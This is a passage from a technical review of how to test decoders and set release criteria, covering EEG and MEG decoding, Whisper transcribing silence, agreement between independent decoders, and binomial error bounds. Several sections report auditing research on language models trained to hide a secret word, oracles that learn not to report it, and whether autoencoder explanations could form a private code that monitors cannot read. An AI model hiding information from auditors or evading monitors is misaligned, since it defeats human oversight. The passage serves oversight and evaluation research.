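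SemKey's developers present the gibberish as a success, and a reader would at least notice it. But the decoder did not abstain, and its 2.71% with real EEG is very low. The older model got 2.04% with its one fixed sentence, and it had the highest BLEU-1 of the three when testers scored outputs only against the original sentences, which is a good reason not to judge such decoders by BLEU alone. A matching test provides better evidence for SemKey. Its text was closer to the true sentence than to any of 23 others 16.2% of the time, against 4.2% by chance.

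### Speech recognisers that transcribe silence

Speech recognition allows much larger tests, because recordings without speech are plentiful and the correct transcript is always empty. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such recordings, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching", probably because Whisper was trained on transcripts of online videos.

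The rate depended heavily on clip length. When the same 200 sounds were cut or joined to different lengths, Whisper transcribed 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips. A test using only ten-second clips would badly understate the problem.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports higher rates for the same model: 61.9% on recordings of quiet rooms, 97.0% on music and 89.9% on other sounds without speech. These rates count only outputs that contain words. If a lone full stop also counts as an answer, the rate is 100% for all three, so a release criterion has to define what counts as an answer before anyone runs the test.

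Training on audio without speech can reduce how often a decoder writes text for non-speech sounds, but the decoder may also learn to write no text when there is speech. A version of Whisper adapted to Malay transcribed only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, but it also wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips of repeated speech. It recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

Zolkepli's remedy was to add synthetic training recordings of a voice actually saying the phrases that Whisper often hallucinates. In 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained on these recordings, the additions reduced false transcripts in 31 pairs and improved recovery of real phrases in 32. The best model produced text for one of the 42 quiet-room clips and recovered 82.7% of the real phrases, but it still produced text for 47.8% of a larger collection of real audio without voices.

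A decoder may be able to abstain without new training. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Null Token Knows* that Whisper-small wrote text for 96.2% of 630 non-speech clips. The model also computes a probability that a clip contains no speech, but ordinary decoding did not reliably act on it. A threshold on that probability cut the 96.2% rate to 4.3% while rejecting at most 10% of real speech clips.

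A harsher method, which retrained the part of the network that ends a transcript, cut the rate to 0.2% but left 67.7% of real speech clips with no text. Borodin and colleagues chose these settings using the same clips they report results for, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They argue that researchers should always report how much speech a method loses alongside how much invented text it prevents.

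### When context makes errors look certain

These controls measure the signal's average contribution. In any single answer, context may still outweigh the signal, and the confidence score may not show this. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal Under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, studied how this happens in MEG.

The decoder takes a three-second window of MEG from someone listening to speech and ranks 1,464 audio clips by how well they match. It then adds a contextual prior, a second set of scores based on the preceding windows. If those windows pointed to a particular sentence, clips from that sentence score higher. The prior raised accuracy from 44.42% to 58.82%, and from 21.72% to 29.98% on a second, Dutch dataset with 825 clips.

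Zhang and Liu used the margin, the gap between the two highest combined scores, as a confidence score. It looked good overall, with an AUROC of 0.87 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

They then took only the windows that the decoder had got wrong before they added the prior, and grouped them by the true clip's original rank. The prior corrected some of these errors and left others wrong. Here AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen corrected answer has a larger margin than a randomly chosen remaining error.

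When the true clip was initially ranked second or third, AUROC was 0.70. The prior corrected 42.4% of these windows in the quarter with the smallest margins and 84.4% in the quarter with the largest. When the true clip was initially ranked 21st to 50th, AUROC was 0.39, so corrections were less likely at larger margins. The correction rate fell from 1.37% in the quarter with the smallest margins to 0.55% in the quarter with the largest.

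The 0.39 is based on few corrections, because corrections from such low ranks are rare. On the Dutch data the figure was 0.41, with an interval that included 0.5, although the reversal was clearer at ranks 6 to 20. The group still matters, because errors whose true clip started below rank 20 made up 46.6% of the errors left after adding the prior.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the reversal. To correct an error, the prior must first close the gap between the true clip and the leader, and only what is left over can become margin:

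margin of a corrected answer ≤ *α* × (prior's highest score − prior's lowest score) − initial gap

If the prior can shift two clips relative to each other by at most 5 points, a true clip that starts 1 point behind can finish up to 4 ahead, but one that starts 4 behind can finish at most 1 ahead. The true clip's initial deficit need not reduce the margin of a remaining error, because that margin may be the gap between two wrong clips. In one case the prior lifted the true clip from 40th place to 7th, while the wrong winner's margin grew from 0.07 to 3.54.

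This limit doesn't guarantee a reversal, which also depends on how large the margins of the remaining errors are. The limit was enough to prove 16 of 21 observed reversals with the prior based on earlier windows, but only 1 of 29 with a prior from a language model scoring single words.

The formula predicts that a larger *α* will let lower-ranked clips win by larger margins. Zhang and Liu changed only *α*, and the reversal moved to lower ranks as predicted. With the word-level language model, given the true preceding words, the largest accuracy gain was 11.20 points, at *α* = 0.5. At *α* = 1 the gain fell to 9.16 points, but larger margins now favoured corrections in every group they could measure. Tuning *α* for accuracy therefore does not settle whether the confidence scores can be trusted.

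Recalibrating the margin does not change this ranking, but keeping the two sets of scores separate improves it. At ranks 21 to 50, the margin within the prior's own scores had an AUROC of 0.937 for telling corrections from remaining errors. The language-model priors were less informative, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.76.

Zhang and Liu then built a decoder that can abstain. It releases a list of up to 20 clips instead of one answer, and small networks estimate how likely each list is to contain the true clip. Zhang and Liu compared versions of the decoder at the same set coverage, meaning that 92% of released lists contained the true clip.

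| What the abstention rule uses | Windows answered | Average list length |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the combined scores | 56.7% | 6.3 |
| Several features of the combined scores | 66.6% | 5.8 |
| The same, plus the signal's own scores | 72.5% | 5.2 |
| The same, plus features of the prior | 74.5% | 5.2 |

Most of the improvement came from better use of the combined scores and from the signal's own scores. The prior's features added only two points overall, but they helped most where errors were hardest to spot. In a related comparison at ranks 21 to 50, these features raised set coverage from 36.4% to 50.8%. About half of the lists released for these windows still lacked the true clip, which is not apparent from the 92% average.

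The experiments used recordings of people listening, the true clip was always among the candidates, and the main prior required knowing where sentences and words began. A decoder that writes free text has none of these advantages. Its developers can still store the signal's score and the language model's score separately, which takes little effort and lets them check which score determined an answer.

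### Shuffling a translation when no true one exists

Comparing scores on real and substitute signals requires knowing the correct answers, which nobody does for animal communication. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a test that needs only the translator's English output. The translator translates a conversation one turn at a time, and the tester measures how often the translated turns make more sense in their original order than in a shuffled order.

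If a translator invents each turn independently, the order of the turns should make no difference to how well its translations fit together. It has to translate each turn separately, because a language model that could read its earlier translations might continue the story and produce inventions that fit together.

Paradise and colleagues tried the test on human languages with little data and on constructed languages, where they could check the results against reference translations. Their measure correlated highly with a standard score based on those references. This supports using the measure to compare translators, but it isn't direct evidence about whales. A translator could also pass the test while being consistently wrong. For example, if it translated every call about food as a remark about the weather, the conversation might still make more sense in its original order than shuffled.

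### What passing leaves unproved

A decoder that does much worse without the real signal must be using something in that signal, but not necessarily brain activity. Scalp electrodes also pick up eye and muscle movements, and swapping recordings between trials removes those clues along with the brain activity. To rule out a suspected clue, testers need a control that keeps it and removes the rest of the signal, as the synthetic MEG did for timing.

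Passing also doesn't mean the decoder can read everything the signal contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found gaps for specific words in activation oracles. They trained language models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on activations from those models. An oracle trained on the model hiding "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf", although one might expect it to become especially good at it.

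The effect was clearest in models trained only to hint at their word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. In models hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

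A simple classifier could still find the hidden word in the oracle's internal numbers, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers partly restored the word's probability. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle had learned not to report a word that was present throughout its training. The effect may not be general, because they tested one 8-billion-parameter model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret.

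A confidence threshold would not reliably catch these failures, because the oracles were often confident in a different word. Tests with noise or swapped activations would not reveal them either, because an oracle that fails on one word still depends on its input for everything else. Testers would have to include the affected word in the test set, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret can't know which word that is.

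## Agreement between independent decoders

Testers can check a decoder without an answer key by building a second one separately, running both on the same signals, and counting how often their answers match. This is attractive for brain-to-text systems used at home and for activation oracles, which usually lack an answer key. But testers can't tell from the count alone whether the two decoders make the same mistakes.

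### What disagreement proves

When two decoders give different answers to an input that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and they disagree on a share *d* of inputs, then:

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*

Two decoders that disagree on 30% of inputs therefore can't both have error rates below 15%.

Agreement alone doesn't set an upper limit on error rates, because two decoders that always agree may both be wrong on every input. Testers can only set an upper limit on one decoder's error rate if they know the other's. Whenever the first decoder is wrong, the second either is also wrong or disagrees with it, so *e*₁ is at most *e*₂ + *d*, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *d* is the rate of disagreement. If an old decoder is wrong on 8% of inputs and a new one disagrees with it on 10%, the new one's error rate is between 2% and 18%.

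For decoders that output a single bit, the relation is exact. If *s* is the share of inputs that both get wrong:

*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*s*

Suppose two such decoders are each right 90% of the time. The value of their agreement depends on how many errors they share.

| Inputs both get wrong | How often they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 98.8% |
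| 5% | 90% | 94.4% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 90% |

The pair that always agrees is the least useful, because the second decoder adds nothing to the first.

Agreement is stronger evidence that two decoders are right when there are many possible answers, as long as wrong answers are spread among them. With fifty equally likely words, two independent mistakes would rarely match. But two brain-to-text decoders with similar language models may produce the same likely sentence whenever the signal is poor.

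### A second opinion on 700 answers

At its threshold of 0.85, the invented decoder releases 700 answers, of which 70 are wrong. Suppose a second decoder gives the same answer on 630 of these inputs, with 602 of the shared answers right and 28 wrong, and is right on the 42 inputs where only the first decoder is wrong.

| | Second decoder right | Second decoder wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First decoder right | 602 | 28 |
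| First decoder wrong | 42 | 28 |

If the developers release only the answers on which both decoders agree, accuracy rises from 90% to 95.6%, and coverage falls from 70% to 63% of the original 1,000 inputs. Raising the first decoder's threshold to 0.95 would give similar accuracy (96%) but reduce coverage to 40%. The second decoder is therefore worth having, although comparing answers can't find the 28 errors where both decoders give the same wrong answer.

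The second decoder is wrong on 56 of the 700 inputs, or 8%. If its errors were independent of the first decoder's 70 errors, the two would share only about six. A tester without labels can't discover that they share more, because the tester sees only 630 agreements and 70 disagreements. Those counts are compatible with any error rate for the first decoder from 0% to 100%.

### Correcting for chance

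Some agreement happens by chance, especially when one answer is common. Two quantum decoders that each report "no flip" on a random 95% of runs will agree 90.5% of the time without using the syndrome at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 0 for these two decoders and 1 for a pair that always agrees.

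Kappa computed on the answers still doesn't measure shared errors. If the right answer is "yes" half the time, the two 90% decoders with independent errors agree on 82% of inputs. Chance would give 50%, so *κ* is 0.64. It is high because both decoders are usually right.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with people, therefore applies kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong. This measure, called error consistency, is 0 when two decoders' errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. For the invented pair, both decoders would be right or both wrong on 83.6% of inputs by chance. The observed figure is 90%, so their error consistency is 0.39.

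*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains this number with a model of two equally accurate decoders, in which the second copies the first's success or failure on some inputs and errs independently on the rest. Error consistency is the share of inputs on which it copies, so 0.39 corresponds to copying on roughly two inputs in five. The measure's possible range depends on how far apart the two accuracies are, and it is undefined if neither decoder makes any errors.

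Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as a match, which makes little sense for text. CAPA, a measure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), counts them as a disagreement. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how often both models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. For the invented pair, that is 28 of 98 inputs, or 29%. If the errors were independent, it would be about 5%. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a score of 0.25.

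All these measures of shared errors require known correct answers, so testers have to compute them on labelled data before they can judge how well agreement indicates correctness on unlabelled data.

### A neural network against matching decoders

Quantum error correction is a good field for measuring shared errors because a simulator can supply as many labelled runs as needed. *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps* (Dentelski, 2026) compared a graph neural network with matching decoders on the same 100 million simulated runs per setting.

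The network learned from simulated examples, whereas a matching decoder calculates, without training, the most likely set of physical errors that would explain the failed parity checks. Standard matching handles the two types of check separately, although one physical error can trigger both. A correlation-aware version accounts for such errors.

The network and the correlation-aware decoder disagreed on at most 1.7% of runs in any setting, but the disagreements were concentrated among failures. On a grid of 9 by 9 data qubits, matching failed on 307,200 runs and the network on 414,621. The network also failed on 46% of the runs where matching failed. These figures imply that the two disagreed on about 0.44% of runs. Their error consistency is 0.39, the same as the invented pair's, although their raw agreement is 99.6% and the invented pair's is 90%.

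Discarding every run on which the two decoders disagree would throw out about one run in 230 and remove just over half of the matching decoder's failures. About 141,000 failures would remain, because both decoders gave the same wrong bit on those runs. If the decoders' errors had been independent, they would have coincided on only about 1,300 runs.

When matching was improved to account for correlations, the share of its failures that the network also made rose from 28% to 46%. This happened because the failures that only matching made fell sharply, from about 487,000 to 166,000, while shared failures fell less, from about 189,000 to 141,000. A growing overlap can therefore be a sign that a decoder has lost its own avoidable errors and that its remaining failures are on inputs that are hard for any decoder.

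Dentelski also tested each decoder's confidence score on the other decoder's answers. On the 9 by 9 grid, the matching score separated the matching decoder's right answers from its failures with an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.980 for the network's score. For the network's answers, its own score had an AUROC of 0.990 and the matching score had 0.976. Each score worked better on its own decoder in nearly every setting. The exception was a 5 by 5 grid, where the network's score was slightly better for both decoders.

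One decoder's confidence score can mislead when used to judge another decoder's answer, because the first decoder may have chosen the opposite answer. In a quarter of the network's failures on the 9 by 9 grid, the matching decoder's nominal confidence in its own answer was at least 99%, and it was right in 81% of those cases. When Dentelski gave the matching score a minus sign wherever the decoders disagreed, its AUROC for predicting the network's failures rose from 0.976 to 0.995, higher than that of the network's own score.

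The second decoder's confidence can help even when both decoders are wrong. In the 40% of runs where the network was most confident, it failed 46 times. Matching, the second decoder, also failed on 35 of those runs, so comparing answers would have missed them. But matching's median confidence on those 35 runs was far below the cut-off for its own most confident 40%.

Dentelski trained the network on the same type of simulated noise as the test runs, and the matching decoder used the correct noise strengths. Neither decoder was trained on a real device, where noise that neither model describes could mislead both. The simulations don't measure how often that would happen.

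### Degrees of independence

"Separately built" can mean anything from a new random seed to an entirely different method. Each further difference can expose more kinds of mistake.

| What differs | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes likely to remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Gaps in the training data, faults in the design |
| Training data | Errors learned from one dataset | Anything missing from both datasets |
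| Architecture | Failures caused by one network's design | Errors in common training data |
| Method | Wrong assumptions in one method | Ambiguous or damaged signals |

Sampling one model repeatedly ranks below even the first row, so agreement between its samples counts only as a confidence score. On questions that ask for rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.906 between two answers from one model and 0.591 between answers from different models.

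Even 0.591 leaves little independent evidence. A common formula for the effective number of independent votes among *n* models, with an average error correlation of *ρ*, is:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Thirty different models with a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.591 are equivalent to 1.65 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1 ÷ *ρ*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts this limit at about 2.6 for its panel of language models that grade text.

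Comparing two decoders can reveal errors even when they differ only in their training data. The activation oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained tended to miss the secret word from their own training, so comparing two oracles trained on different words would have exposed the problem.

Choosing a model from another family also helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, the errors of language-model judges correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The panel of 21 judges was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge.

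Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, those that shared a company or an architecture had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for both factors.

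*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem among newer models used as judges. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. When a leading model was paired with an open-weight model, the correlation was only 0.07. A weaker decoder can therefore give a more informative second opinion than another strong one, though its extra errors will also cause more false alarms.

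Using a different method doesn't always make errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that score text against a rubric, and found that the two made correlated errors. It lists possible causes, including unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, which a new method would not remove.

Testers therefore need to measure how different two decoders are. Tieman and Markou compared 38 language models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their answers. On separate tests, the most different pairs shared fewer wrong answers than the most similar pairs, with chance-corrected scores of 0.086 and 0.167 respectively. Independent errors would give a score of zero, so even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance.

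### When a shared error looks like confirmation

Shared errors do the most harm when people treat agreement as proof. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a Claude model on 15 questions that both got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on ten (67%), compared with 31% expected by chance, and both tended to repeat these shared answers when sampled again. The sample is small, but a user would feel safest trusting answers like these, which both models give repeatedly.

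*ClinEdge* (2026) gives a medical example. Seven AI systems all missed the same second fracture on a hip X-ray, and six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. Across all 32 cases, pairs of systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% expected if their errors were independent. This gives an error consistency of about 0.23, which is lower than in the quantum example, but in some cases consulting all seven systems was still no better than consulting one.

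A majority vote can also do worse than the best decoder alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often missed the right answer.

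For the same reason, a second decoder's answers make a poor answer key. When Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to mark another's, models less accurate than the marker scored too high, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and more accurate models scored too low.

Decoders can appear to share an error when the answer key is wrong, because every decoder that gives the right answer is marked wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on 41 questions and found an average correlation of 0.43 between their patterns of right and wrong answers. After a provisional review of the grading, the correlation fell to 0.21. When every decoder is marked wrong on an input, testers should check its label before attributing the error to the decoders.

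### Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that most of them fail together falls quickly as the number of programs grows.

The Knight–Leveson experiment tested in 1986 whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

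In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 attempted programs, 48 passed a screening test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

The main cause was a plausible shortcut in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle passing through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Different agents made this mistake in different languages, so varying the agent and the language did not remove it.

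Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs and found a mean of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 per single program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups. Voting removed the unusual failures of individual programs but almost none of the failures caused by the common mistake.

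### Estimating error from disagreement

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) shows that disagreement can estimate accuracy without labels. It proves that the expected disagreement between two networks equals their expected error rate if the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that when 80% of them choose an answer, that answer is right 80% of the time.

Suppose that, on each of a set of questions with two possible answers, 80% of networks choose the same answer, and that this answer is right 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen networks then disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A random network disagrees with the right answer equally often, so its error rate is also 32%. In experiments, a single pair of networks trained separately on the same data was often enough for a good estimate of the error rate.

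*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) objects that this calibration condition is so strong that the result follows almost immediately from it. If A were right only half the time in the example, the networks would still disagree 32% of the time, but their error rate would be 50%. Checking the condition on new data requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

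Calibration isn't the only way to get the right estimate. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an identity that, for two decoders with two possible answers, reduces to:

first decoder's accuracy − agreement rate = *e*₂ − 2*s*

The agreement rate equals the first decoder's accuracy whenever the first decoder shares exactly half of the second's errors. The invented pair meets this condition on the 700 answers, since the first decoder shares 28 of the second's 56 errors, so both rates are 90%. But a tester without labels could not know that this was more than a coincidence.

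Dentelski's results show how such an estimate can drift. The disagreement rates below for correlation-aware matching and the neural network follow from the two decoders' failure counts and the share of failures they have in common.

| Grid of data qubits | Matching error rate | Network error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 1.09% | 0.94% | 0.72% |
| 7 by 7 | 0.60% | 0.73% | 0.71% |
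| 9 by 9 | 0.31% | 0.41% | 0.44% |

The rate at which the two decoders disagree roughly matches their error rates across the grid sizes. It is too low on the smallest grid, where the decoders share more of their errors, and higher than either decoder's error rate on the largest. An engineer could use it to notice a large change in a running machine, but it is not reliable enough for a release criterion.

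Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, lower a system's confidence score when its component models disagree about a fact. They then use labelled data to set a confidence threshold that statistically bounds the expected rate of false discoveries. With that rate limited to 2%, their system had a recall of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler methods. This guarantee comes from the labelled data, so it doesn't depend on the models being independent.

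### Why reconstruction is not a second opinion

A natural language autoencoder appears to have a built-in independent check. When the reconstructor closely rebuilds an activation from the verbaliser's description, the two models' interpretations of it seem to match.

The two models, however, are far from independent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), both start as copies of the language model under study and first learn from the same set of summaries written by Claude. They then train together. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstructor succeeds, and the reconstructor learns from whatever the verbaliser writes.

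Joint training could in principle produce a private code that only the two models can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. The more serious problem is that a false statement in plain English can still improve reconstruction. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, an explanation that names a king the text never mentions still helps the reconstructor recover the right subject.

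In one test, researchers deleted individual claims from explanations and measured the effect on reconstruction. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the subject hurt more than removing unrelated false claims. These differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is at best a weak check on any single claim. During training, reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

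In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a worse trend on three open models, where an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose as reconstruction improved (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96). The original text failed to support, or contradicted, 76% to 93% of the claims in explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. But another model could still use these explanations to answer questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties with 79% to 86% accuracy.

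Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, directly tested how well the reconstructor distinguishes the true explanation of an activation from alternatives. It picked the true explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. When the alternatives were fluent versions of the true explanation with one claim made false, it picked the true version only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%.

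This test covered one released autoencoder and only claims that could be checked against the conversation. No transcript could be used to check a claim about what a model intends, such as Šekrst and Geld's example that a state responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. The test also treated the verbaliser's original explanation as true. But the reconstructor had an advantage no human auditor has, because its output could be compared with the real activation.

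Independent confirmation has to come from evidence outside the pair. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. In another case, the model reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out the answer. A separate method for tracing which internal features influence an output supported this. Either check could have contradicted the explanation, even if the reconstructor had rebuilt the activation well.

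## How many test cases a bound needs

A release criterion is a claim about how the decoder will perform on future inputs, but a test covers only a sample of inputs. The hypothetical decoder got 630 of its 700 released answers right, or 90%. Its accuracy on future inputs could be a few points higher or lower.

### Meeting a bound and demonstrating it

Suppose the criterion is a selective accuracy of at least 90%. If testers require only 90% on the test set, they will release some decoders that fall short. A decoder whose true selective accuracy is 89% makes 70 or fewer errors in 700 answers, and so passes, about 22% of the time.

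A stricter test asks how bad the decoder could be and still plausibly get this result. Testers choose a failure probability *δ*, often 5%. If the decoder made *k* errors in *n* answers, they look for the error rate *b* that satisfies:

chance of at most *k* errors in *n* answers, if the true error rate is *b* = *δ*

Statisticians call *b* the exact binomial limit, or Clopper–Pearson limit. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, a method for deciding which language-model answers to release, write it in a form that most statistical software can compute:

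*b* = BetaInv(1 − *δ*; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative probability. For 70 errors in 700 answers, *b* is 12.1%, so the test supports an accuracy of at least 87.9% with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that over many tests, the procedure gives too favourable a limit at most 5% of the time.

To demonstrate 90% accuracy, the decoder may make at most 56 errors in 700 answers, which means getting 92% right. A decoder with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do that well only 4% of the time. With 57 errors allowed, the chance would be 5.5%, which is slightly too high.

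| Released answers | Most errors allowed | Accuracy needed on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 96.0% |
| 200 | 12 | 94.0% |
| 700 | 56 | 92.0% |
| 7,000 | 658 | 90.6% |

Testing ten times as many answers shrinks the margin above 90% by a factor of about three. Only released answers count, so getting 700 takes about 1,000 test inputs at 70% coverage and about 3,500 at 20%. Coverage also has a lower bound, which is 67.5% when 1,000 inputs yield 700 answers.

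Some good decoders also fail the stricter test. With 700 answers, a decoder passes 54% of the time if its true accuracy is 92%, 87% of the time if it is 93%, and almost always if it is 94%. Developers who expect their decoder to be only slightly better than the criterion therefore need a much larger test.

The exact limit matters most for small tests. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many cases roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using them for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, and one of its examples is a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. If a model gets all 20 right, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width, as if the model could never fail. The exact 95% lower limit on its accuracy is 86%.

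These limits apply to anything testers can count, including accuracy, coverage, agreement between decoders and false positives. Expected calibration error needs the intervals described earlier because it is not a simple count.

### When the test finds no failures

If a decoder answers none of *n* out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that it should refuse, the limit has a simple form:

*b* = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

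By the rule of three, finding no false positives in 300 inputs supports an upper bound of about 1% on the false-positive rate, while finding none in 50 supports only a bound of about 6%. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million inputs, testers need about three million inputs without one.

With one false positive in 300 inputs, the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 1.6%. To show a rate below 1%, testers need 473 inputs if there is one false positive and 628 if there are two. They have to fix the number of inputs in advance, because the 5% failure probability no longer holds if they keep adding inputs until the result looks good.

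The rule also applies to published results. The best of Zolkepli's Whisper models wrote text for one of 42 quiet-room clips, or 2.4%. The 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 11%.

Each kind of OOD input needs its own set of test cases. If the developers name five kinds and want to show that the decoder answers fewer than 1% of inputs of each kind, they need about 300 inputs of each, or 1,500 in all, and the decoder has to refuse every one. Pooling 60 of each would show only that the rate is below 1% for that particular mixture.

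### Choosing a threshold with guaranteed risk

The limits above apply to a single threshold. If a developer computes them for many thresholds and picks the one that abstains least while still passing, the probability that the bound fails can be well above 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, correct for this with a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk.

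Its inputs are a trained predictor, a confidence score, *m* labelled examples that the predictor has not trained on, a target error rate and a failure probability *δ*. It then runs a binary search:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the answers at or above the threshold, and the errors among them.
3. Compute the exact binomial limit on the error rate, using *δ* ÷ *K* in place of *δ*, where *K* is log₂ *m* rounded up.
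4. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to release more answers. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat until the search has tried *K* thresholds, halving the remaining range each time.

The search returns a threshold and an upper limit on the error rate among released answers. By the theorem, the chance that the true error rate exceeds that limit is less than *δ*. With 1,000 examples, the search tries ten thresholds, so an overall *δ* of 5% is split into 0.5% for each.

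The developer has to read the returned limit as well as the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the limit may be far from the target if the confidence score ranks answers badly.

One test of the procedure used CIFAR-10, with *δ* at 0.1%, a target error of 1%, and about 5,000 images for choosing the threshold. The network answered 78.6% of the remaining images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

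In their other results, having more answers let the procedure get closer to its target error rate. With a target of 2% on CIFAR-100, the chosen threshold released answers for about 1,000 of the tuning images, and the error rate among them was only 1.19%. With the same target on ImageNet, a network released answers for nearly 15,000 tuning images, and the error rate was 1.81%.

### Learn-then-Test

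*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The method also works for other settings and other kinds of error. Its inputs are a trained model, labelled examples, a list of candidate thresholds, a limit on the error rate and a failure probability *δ*.

1. For each threshold, assume that its true error rate is above the limit.
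2. Compute a p-value. For selective accuracy, this is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Reject the assumption where the p-value is small enough, after correcting for the number of thresholds.
4. Return every threshold for which the assumption was rejected.

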